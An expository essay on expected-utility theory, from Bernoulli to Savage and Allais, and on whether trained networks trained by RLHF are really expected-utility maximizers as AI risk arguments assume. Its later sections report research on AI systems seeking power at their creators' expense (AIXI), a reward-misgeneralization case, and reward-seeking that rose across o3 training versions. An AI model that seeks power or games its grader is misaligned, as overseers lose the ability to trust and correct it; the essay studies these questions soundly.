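# Expected-Utility Maximization in AI Risk Arguments: An Idealization of Human Choice Applied to Trained Networks

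## Expected utility and the human choices it was built to describe

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical theory of choice between options with uncertain results. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians, economists and statisticians developed the theory mostly between the 1920s and the 1950s, with human choices in mind, such as gambling, shopping, investing and buying insurance.

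Writers on AI risk later adopted the theory. Many of their arguments treat an advanced AI system as an expected-utility maximizer and infer from that how it would behave. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and their developers do not usually write a utility function into them. Someone who calls such a network an expected-utility maximizer may be stating a definition, predicting what capable systems will become, using a simplified model, or drawing an analogy with people. How much the argument proves depends on which of these is meant, and that is hard to judge without first knowing what the theory means when applied to people.

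### Why an average of utilities

The oldest rule for valuing a gamble is based only on money. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's 1654 letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes when a game breaks off early. Pascal proposed that each player should get the average of the sums he might have won, weighted by their probabilities.

Someone following the rule would pay any price for a ticket in certain lotteries, which hardly anyone would actually do. One such lottery pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average payout, so the average is infinite. The rule also ignores how much money a person has. Someone who will go hungry without her last dollar has good reason not to stake it on an even chance of winning $2.

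Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, and Gabriel Cramer, independently, replied that an extra dollar brings less satisfaction the more dollars one already has, so a person should average the utility of her wealth. Bernoulli suggested the logarithm as everyone's utility function. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) thought nobody had yet found a better rule of thumb, but he did not trust it at the extremes. Logarithmic utility implies that a man worth a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping his fortune and flipping a coin to end up with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million, which Savage found "preposterous".

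By the early twentieth century many economists had stopped believing in numerical utilities. If a woman prefers plums to pears and pears to apples, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record her ranking, but so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Vilfredo Pareto showed generally that where choices involve no risk, any rescaling that keeps the order fits the same behaviour. The expected-utility rule needs more information than such choices provide, because an average depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in the 1920s that choices under uncertainty provide the missing information, but his essays had little influence at the time.

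The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who made the idea famous, measured utility with gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose we ask the woman with the fruit to trade a pear for a gamble that gives her either a plum or an apple, and she tells us the lowest chance of a plum she would accept. If she holds out for 90%, she values a pear almost as much as a plum. If 10% is enough, she values it only a little more than an apple.

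### The four axioms

The objects of the theory are lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. Let L, M and N be lotteries. Write L ≽ M if a person likes L at least as well as M, L ≻ M if she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. Write pL + (1−p)N for the compound lottery that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in their modern form, are these:

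- Completeness. For any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. She can compare any two lotteries, however odd the pairing.
- Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Her preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity. If L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which M ~ pL + (1−p)N. Nothing is so good or so terrible that no probability can balance it.
- Independence. For any N and any p above zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them as it was.

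An agent is "coherent" here if its preferences satisfy these axioms. Two of the four have caused most of the trouble. One is independence, which was not on the original list. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash each proposed it separately in the years after the book came out, according to *The normative decision theory in economics* (Małecka, 2019).

The other is completeness, which requires that no pair of options be left unranked. A person choosing between a life as a clarinettist and a life as a lawyer may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equally good. If she did regard them as equally good, adding £100 to the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. Very often it doesn't, and her preferences are then incomplete. Savage considered allowing unranked pairs but decided against it. He guessed that the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism, though he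 conceded that only an enthusiastic attempt could show whether he was right.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u such that, for every pair of lotteries, she likes L at least as well as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and L gives prize x₁ with probability p₁, prize x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. This is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The converse holds too: anyone who ranks lotteries by such a formula satisfies the axioms.

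The proof assigns the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the person finds getting any prize in between for sure exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst prizes. The prize's utility is the chance of the best prize in that gamble. By independence, she can swap each prize in any lottery for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Only the best and worst prizes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Since a larger chance of the best prize is better than a smaller one, ranking lotteries by that sum reproduces her preferences.

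Only the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If u fits a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but agree on which of two temperature differences is larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who also compared utility to heat, pointed out that physicists needed a theory of heat before they could measure it precisely, so economists need not wait until they can measure satisfaction to theorize about it.

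### A worked example

Ruth is offering us her preferences over sums between nothing and £100. Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. She is indifferent between £40 for sure and a 50% chance of £100. Therefore

u(£40) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

So far the theory has predicted nothing. If Ruth had wanted a 70% chance before she would give up the £40, u(£40) would have been 0.7, and the theory would have fitted that answer equally well. It makes its first prediction when she is offered a choice between £40 for sure and a 60% chance of £100. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so the theory predicts that she takes the gamble. If she takes the £40 instead, either the theory is wrong about her or her tastes have changed since the last question.

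This prediction is a safe one. Anybody with transitive preferences who prefers a better chance of £100 to a worse one will behave the same way, so many rival theories predict it too. A riskier prediction comes from halving the chances in the original pair. A 50% chance of £40 has expected utility 0.25, and so does a 25% chance of £100. Ruth should again be indifferent, and she should prefer a 30% chance of £100 to a 50% chance of £40. This prediction depends on the independence axiom. A person who liked the £40 partly because it was certain loses that reason once both options are gambles, and she might now clearly prefer the chance of £100.

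Each additional question about a person's choices gives the theory another chance to fail. With ten prizes, two utilities are set by choosing the scale's zero and unit, and eight well-chosen questions determine the rest. The same prizes can be combined into unlimited gambles, and every further choice between them is a test. A utility function that is fitted to past choices and never used to predict another has passed no test.

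### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Mathematics can't establish whether Ruth's do, because that depends on facts about her.

In the proof, the preferences come first and the utilities are derived from them. Ruth need not multiply anything or have a quantity of satisfaction in her head. Anyone who says she takes the gamble because it has the higher expected utility is adding to the theorem a view about what produces her choices. Philosophers mostly regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists mostly treat them as mere representations of preference. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these views mentalistic and behaviouristic, respectively.

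The axioms also don't specify what people want, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy them. For most of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone in the economy is after money, but they called their standpoint "mainly opportunistic" because it let them get on with the theory of games. The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so Ruth's 0.5 can't be meaningfully compared with anyone else's.

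Buchak points out that the instruction "maximize expected utility" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person should maximize the expectation of the utility function she already has, or only that there should be some utility function whose expectation she maximizes. Only the second, weaker instruction is equivalent to obeying the axioms. She can comply with it by having orderly preferences of any kind, and she need not serve any prior goal.

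### Savage: probabilities out of preferences

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory that covered them, and he illustrated it with an omelette. You have broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, lies beside it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequence of each act depends on whether the egg is good. If it is good, breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette. If it is rotten, breaking it into the bowl wastes the five good eggs and you have no omelette, while breaking it into the saucer leaves you with a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

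Savage calls the possible conditions of the world "states" and defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. The expected utility of an act f is then

EU(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

where act f leads to consequence x₁ if event E₁ obtains, and so on, and P is the person's own probability. With some invented numbers, say that a six-egg omelette is worth 1, the same with a saucer to wash 0.95, a five-egg omelette with a saucer 0.75, and no omelette 0. If you think the egg is 90% likely to be good, the bowl scores 0.90 and the saucer 0.93, so you should dirty the saucer. At 99% the bowl scores 0.99 and the saucer about 0.95, and you should go ahead and crack it in.

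Savage wanted to infer probabilities like the 90% from what people choose, rather than ask them how confident they feel. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer him a dollar if the one he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, that counts as his considering it more likely to be good. Savage postulates that the size of the prize doesn't affect which egg he picks. A further postulate in effect lets the man compare any event with the results of a long series of coin tosses, which turns his judgments of "more probable than" into numbers.

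Savage's best-known postulate grew out of what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman deciding whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. In the formal version, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, then preference between them depends only on their consequences when it does. Economists treat this as the counterpart of the independence axiom for cases where the probabilities are not given.

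Savage proved from seven postulates of this kind that a person's preferences between acts determine both a probability function, which represents their beliefs and is unique, and a utility function, which represents their desires and is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. He called his theory "highly idealized". The person it describes makes no logical mistakes, and so cannot be uncertain about the ten-thousandth digit of π. Strictly speaking, this person also makes only one decision, which is to choose a complete policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage thought actually doing this would be "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

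Savage applied the theory to "small worlds", limited problems like his omelette example in which a person ignores nearly everything else. He admitted that he had no rule for choosing the small world, and suspected that the choice had to rest on judgement and experience because no sharp general rule was possible. So the theory applies only after somebody has decided what the options are and which uncertainties matter. People can usually be relied on to do this sensibly.

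### Revealed preference

Other economists had been trying to describe choice without making claims about what goes on in the chooser's mind. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices alone. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand without utility, using only a condition on purchases. The condition is that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

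Some purchases can't be explained by any fixed utility function on which more goods are better than fewer. For example, in a week when bread costs £1 a loaf and wine £2 a bottle, a shopper buys one loaf and four bottles for £9, although four loaves and one bottle would have cost her £6. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and one bottle for £9, although last week's basket would have cost £6. Each week she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining £3 on more goods, so the function would have to rank each basket above the other.

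Sydney Afriat, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967), worked out exactly when a finite record of purchases does fit a utility function. Say that a basket beats another if the shopper bought it at a time when the other cost no more. The record fits if and only if it contains no cycle, in which basket A beats B, B beats C and so on back to A, with at least one of the rejected baskets strictly cheaper than the one she bought. The bread and wine make a cycle of length two. Afriat also gave an equivalent condition which one can check by solving inequalities. Let pₜ be the prices in week t and xₜ the basket. The record fits if and only if there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

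Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here Uₜ stands for the utility of week t's basket and λₜ for the value of an extra pound that week. Given a solution, one can construct a complete utility function that fits every recorded purchase.

The theorem gives economists a real test, but the test is weak in some conditions. If prices never change and the shopper spends more each week, her choices cannot form a cycle, so she passes whatever she buys. The theorem also concerns utility rather than expected utility. Shopping baskets contain no gambles, so the utility numbers only rank the baskets. A shopper who passes the test may still violate the independence axiom when she buys lottery tickets.

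Savage shared some of this attitude. He thought it very important that preferences show up in decisions between acts, and he disliked relying on introspection, but he saw a difficulty in principle. Suppose a hot man would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim, and we can't easily find out how he ranks the other two, because a man who has already had his swim faces a different choice. Savage passed on a solution from his colleague W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, we draw two of them at random, and he gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three honestly.

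Another, easier method is to ask people what they would do in an imagined situation. Savage considered this a compromise between economy and rigour for studying actual behaviour, but just the right method for a person checking his own decisions for consistency.

### Description or norm

That last remark depends on the distinction between reading a theory of choice descriptively, as an account of what people do, and reading it normatively, as a standard for choosing well. If someone's choice departs from the theory, that is evidence against the theory on the descriptive reading, but a mistake by the chooser on the normative one.

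Von Neumann and Morgenstern lean towards describing human choice. On the first page of their book, they trace its problems to attempts at an "exact description" of how individuals try to obtain the most utility, or entrepreneurs the most profit. They planned no empirical research and proposed to rely on commonplace experience of human behaviour. One of their headings is "The Problem of Rational Behavior", so the consumer they describe is idealized. But Małecka finds that they did not mean the axioms as standards that individuals ought to meet. Savage, who did use them that way, warned his readers that von Neumann and Morgenstern might not want that reading attributed to them.

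In 1938, Samuelson was also trying to describe behaviour, that of shoppers in markets. Małecka reports, however, that he attacked expected utility as a description of behaviour under risk, and defended it as a norm only after he became convinced that the independence axiom was a compelling requirement of rationality. Savage had used expected utility with Milton Friedman in 1948 to explain why people take the risks they do, but he later defended it as a norm too, partly because of Samuelson's letters and arguments.

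By the time of his book Savage could set out both readings side by side, using logic as his model. We expect people to believe the obvious consequences of what they already believe. As psychology this is rough but handy. The main use of logic, however, is to catch our own inconsistencies. In the same way one can take his postulates as a "crude and shallow empirical theory" of how people decide, good enough in limited areas, while their main use for him was to "police my own decisions for consistency". What could he say to someone who violates the postulates and is happy that way? Not much, he admitted. He could only report that when he catches himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels the same discomfort as when he catches himself in a contradiction, and that he never finds it hard to reverse one of the three. (Others defend transitivity with the money pump, a series of trades,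 each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss.)

Savage thought his postulates might also serve as predictions about animals, and that "person" might cover a family, a corporation or a nation. He included organizations because economists had found that they sometimes behaved like individual people. That reason is empirical, so one has to observe how a corporation behaves before applying the theory to it.

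### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put some choices to the participants at a conference in Paris on decision making under risk. In Savage's version there are two situations. In the first a person chooses between

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain; and
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second she chooses between

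- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing; and
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people take Gamble 1, because a chance at a very large fortune does not make up for even a small risk of missing out on a large one. Many of the same people take Gamble 4, because its prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same, at 10% rather than 11%. Both choices seem sensible, but no utility function makes both maximize expected utility.

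To see this, write the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 as u(0), u(500) and u(2500). Preferring Gamble 1 means that

u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.89 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(500) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 means that

0.10 u(2500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500),

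which contradicts the line above. It makes no difference how much or how little the person cares about money, or how cautious she is. Any utility function at all will fail.

The Paris episode was thin evidence. Małecka describes it as closer to a thought experiment, which researchers began to follow up with proper experiments only in the 1960s, and some early laboratory work seemed to favour expected utility. But Savage readily conceded the descriptive point, writing that the theory makes factual predictions, many of which anyone can easily see to be false. He thought it could still be useful where its errors are not devastating, much as physicists keep using theories they know to be only roughly true.

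Savage also warned against defending the theory by supplying a hidden motive for every choice that seems to contradict it. A pilot might risk his life on a stunt, apparently for nothing. Perhaps he needs to impress his colleagues, so the stunt serves as advertising and fits the theory. The explanation that he needs to prove his courage to himself is less convincing. Supplying such motives indefinitely makes the theory empty, and Savage knew of no firm rule for when to stop.

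The violation that bothered him more was his own. When he first met the two situations he immediately chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. He then imagined the four gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
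| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, his choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. He can therefore consider only tickets 1 to 11, for which both situations offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he considered that he had corrected an error.

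Leonard Savage used the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 to explain how a matter of taste can contain an error. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realizes his error.

Savage says openly that his reasoning about the tickets amounts to repeated use of the sure-thing principle, so his defence gives a person who doubts the principle no independent reason to accept it. It does give her a way of laying out the problem in which the principle is hard to resist. But the layout assumes that the losing ticket in Gamble 2 is the same as a losing ticket in Gamble 4, and the original gambles, which have percentages and no tickets, don't imply this. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision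 under uncertainty* (1987), a paper on the encounter between Allais and Savage, treats their dispute as one about the normative standing of independence. It suggests moving the debate to transitivity and to the "reduction principle", on which only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter to a choice. A person who rejects the reduction principle can accept the table without basing her choice on it.

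Savage accepted that the norm could face counterexamples. In his view, someone who thinks the matter through and still wants both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. When he thought it through himself, he found that he did not want both. This is a kind of test, but it depends on a person who can examine her own choices, feel that something is wrong, and change her mind.

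Most of the profession agreed with him. Fishburn (1988) wrote in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* that the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Ramsey and Savage had become the "quintessential paradigms" of rational decision making. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky likewise took expected utility as the norm when they measured how far people depart from it. Historians disagree about whether economists fell back on expected utility as a norm because it had failed as a description of behavior, or had held both views almost from the start. Samuelson defended the norm before the Paris conference, which suggests that the descriptive failure does not fully explain the normative view.

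The norm is also disputed. Małecka argues that the axioms at most spell out what it means to call a choice rational, which does not show that anyone ought to choose that way. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) makes a more modest claim for the theory than Savage did. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, who knows the odds and the stakes. In his view, the two are sometimes similar enough for the comparison to be convincing, but other arguments can be better.

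## The view that the utility maximizer is a definition

An engineer can define a "rational agent" as a system that maximizes expected utility, and then try to build one, without settling whether people obey the axioms or ought to. Since she makes no claim about how people choose, the Allais choices are not evidence against her. On this view, the maximizer in an AI risk argument is a defined object, like a circle in geometry, and the argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling human beings.

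### From economics to the AI textbook

In 1982 the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing a machine by its knowledge, goals and available actions, and predicting that it will select an action if it knows the action leads to one of its goals. Wellman, in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995), thought this principle too crude because it gives little guidance on choosing between actions that achieve goals to different degrees. He recommended the economists' version, in which preferences come in degrees. He wrote that AI aims to turn the economists' assumption of rationality into "an operationally viable approximation".

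The idea reached students through the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the best expected score on a "performance measure", given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designers built in. The chapter counts even a clock as a simple agent and says that most clocks always do the right thing.

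Russell and Norvig have an outside observer set the agent's performance measure. They considered asking agents how happy they were with their own performance, but some could not answer, and others would fool themselves, like people who decide they never wanted what they failed to get. For a vacuum-cleaning robot, the measure might be the amount of dirt picked up in an eight-hour shift, though they warn in a footnote that a clever robot would then bring in dirt each morning to clean it up. The observer chooses the measure first and then judges the machine by it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a person's preferences and derived the utilities from them.

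The chapter introduces utility with the example of an automated taxi. A taxi whose only goal is to reach the passenger's destination has no way to trade speed against safety, or to weigh the likelihood of success against its importance. A utility function over states of the world makes both possible. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* applies the concept of rationality to agents in "any imaginable environment".

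*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) calls Savage's version of expected utility the "de facto theory of rationality" in AI and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical rewards. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI researchers as trying to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", a real version of the perfectly rational person of neoclassical economics. Parkes and Wellman call this new species *machina economicus*.

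Writers on AI risk adopted the definition. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and describes this as a substantive assumption. But the paper treats it as an assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational (roughly, good at getting what one wants), and as the standard one in machine learning and AI safety. The paper leaves open what the agent ultimately wants.

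### Why the theorem carries over to machines

The representation theorem applies to any ranking of lotteries that satisfies four conditions, whether the ranking belongs to a person, a corporation or a chess program. The proof uses only these conditions, so the objection that computers have no feelings, or that their "preferences" are nothing like ours, doesn't reveal a gap in it.

Parkes and Wellman suggest that economists' normative theories may prove more relevant to AIs than to humans, because engineers can keep changing a program until it behaves as the theory requires. Economists had to take people as they were and assume that they were rational.

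In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, Parkes gave the example of Internet advertising. Economists had worked out how to design markets in which each participant does best by truthfully revealing their utility function. He said that human societies have few such markets, but that advertising systems full of automated trading agents put the theory into practice. His other example was a program that had effectively solved a two-player form of poker. Within that game, the program does what the theory prescribes for a perfect player, whether or not it plays like a human.

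A risk argument that starts from the definition is equally general. A proof that maximizers with most goals would try to gain resources would apply even to maximizers unlike any creature that has ever lived.

### Meeting the condition

The drawback of this generality is that every conclusion is conditional on the system satisfying the axioms. To apply a conclusion to a particular system, someone has to show that the system satisfies them, which can't be done from the definition alone.

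For some programs this is easy. Suppose a programmer writes a delivery planner with a utility of 10 for delivering a parcel on time, 4 for delivering it late and 0 for losing it. On the motorway the planner estimates a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving late, which gives

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

On the mountain road it estimates a 90% chance of arriving on time, a 5% chance of arriving late and a 5% chance of losing the parcel in a ravine, which gives

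0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.2.

The planner takes the mountain road. If the parcel contains a donor kidney, the programmer can change the 0 to −50. The mountain road then scores 6.7, and the planner switches to the motorway. She knows that the planner maximizes expected utility because she wrote the line of code that does it, and she can predict how its choices will change when she edits a number.

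Even a program of this kind meets the condition exactly only when its problem is small or simple. Ortega and colleagues note that outside very restricted classes of problems, nobody can feasibly calculate the policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, that the theory prescribes. If a program has an accurate model of its world and can observe the world's full state, efficient methods find the best policy. If it must learn how the world works, or can observe only part of it, there is no known efficient way to find the exact best policy, so designers simplify the problem or accept an approximation. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that perfect rationality is out of reach in many complex real-world settings and "will almost surely remain so". Most engineered systems therefore fall short of the definition, and anyone who bases a risk argument on the definition needs to say how closely a system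 must approximate it for the argument to apply.

This work is still necessary even though one can always *describe* a system as a maximizer. Russell and Norvig say that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", and in the next sentence they move on to agents that possess an explicit one. These are very different properties, as their own example of a pocket calculator shows. When it finds square roots, its answers are almost perfectly accurate, but its program just repeats a simple calculation until the answer is close enough, and doesn't need to represent the performance measure we judge it by.

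The description also applies too easily. As Ortega and colleagues note, for any policy one can devise an objective that it optimizes. If we assign 1 to everything a network does and 0 to everything it might have done instead, the network is a perfect maximizer. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar point with a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. Everything maximizes that function, so calling a system a maximizer of it is always true but doesn't help predict what the system will do.

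A description that fits rocks cannot support the conclusion that an AI will seize resources, because rocks don't. To support that conclusion, researchers have to specify in advance which outcomes the utility function is about and rule out gerrymandered functions. A system may then turn out not to fit the description. This work is unfinished. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, Levine (2026) asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has goals or beliefs.

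### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

The purest example of an agent defined as a maximizer is AIXI, a mathematical description of a general learner that maximizes the total reward it expects over its lifetime. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they chose. The paper also notes that developers of the leading systems now rely mainly on next-token prediction (training a network to predict how a text continues), though reinforcement learning is still important.

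Language models look like utility maximizers because of their reinforcement learning. In one widely used version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network called a reward model. The developers first give the language model a prompt, such as a request to explain the tides, and have it write two answers. A person, or sometimes another language model, picks the better one. The developers then use many such picks to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score.

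To connect scores with picks, they commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. If the reward model gives one explanation of the tides 2.0 and the other 0.6, the difference is 1.4. Since e^(−1.4) is about 0.247, the predicted chance that the rater picks the first explanation is 1/1.247, or about 80%. The penalty in training is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's actual pick, so it is about 0.2 if she picked the first explanation and about 1.6 if she picked the second. The training program adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty over all the picks, so a surprising pick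 changes the scores more than an expected one.

The resulting scores look like utilities, but the Bradley–Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it with gambles. Nearly everyone will prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, so a typo can lower an answer's score a lot even if nobody minds it much. Every utility can also be doubled without changing any preference, but doubling the two scores above would turn the 80% into 94%. Nobody asked the raters whether they would swap a decent answer for an even chance of a brilliant one or a terrible one, so their picks give no reason to think that the *average* score is the right thing to maximize.

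The formula also makes the raters' judgments look more consistent than they are. If raters have different priorities, a majority might prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle, so the reward model will rank the three answers or tie them.

### What a network learns from its reward

Next the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest algorithm, after the network gives answer y to prompt x, its internal numbers θ change by

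Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

Here r is the answer's score, b is a typical score for comparison, η is a small step size, and π(y | x) is the probability the network gave this answer. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. The program takes a step in that direction if the score is above b and in the opposite direction if it is below b.

In this formula the reward is only a multiplier. It determines how far and in which direction the training program moves the network's parameters. If any part of this system is designed to maximize reward, it is the training program. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and developers can delete the reward model after training without changing how the language model answers.

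Training strengthens whatever processing produced the high-scoring answers, but quite different processing can produce the same answers, so the training program does not determine what the network has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and the difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin.

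Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually find a policy that maximizes reward. But the theorems typically assume that the learner tries every action in every situation over and over, and a language model could never try every possible answer to even one prompt.

In many systems the official objective isn't pure reward maximization anyway, because developers also penalize the network for straying from its earlier behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes the resulting agent as one that trades off expected utility against deviation from a default policy. With the usual penalty, the best possible network gives each answer a probability proportional to

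π₀(y | x) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability under the earlier network and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the two explanations of the tides are the only possible answers, and the earlier network gave each of them half the time. With β = 1, the ideal result of training is a network that gives the better explanation 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. An agent that maximized expected reward would give the better one every time. So even if this kind of training worked perfectly, it would not produce a maximizer of the reward model's scores.

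A network might still come to pursue reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. This test concerns choices, so an agent could pass it without representing reward internally.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, use a stricter definition. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They stress that a model can consistently earn high reward without doing this. But they found that reward-seeking trended upward on some coding and alignment tasks across successive versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. This is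 not too surprising, since a language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning that is already there.

The result is evidence against the view that reward can never become a network's goal. It gives much less support to the claim that o3 maximizes expected reward. A model can lean towards what it thinks the grader wants without weighing every option's chances of reward, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context.

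### A survey of alignment papers

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values still relies on the language of utility. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and judged that 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, in their technical framework. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, and 79% did not define or describe what they meant by "values".

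These figures cover one part of the field. Smart and colleagues started with four highly cited papers on training models from human preferences, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, sorted these by number of citations, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment as more than a passing mention. Researchers who cite papers on preference training will often be doing it themselves, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximization is an inherent part of preference training. The 87% is therefore weak evidence about alignment researchers who start somewhere else, such as those trying to decipher a network's internal workings.

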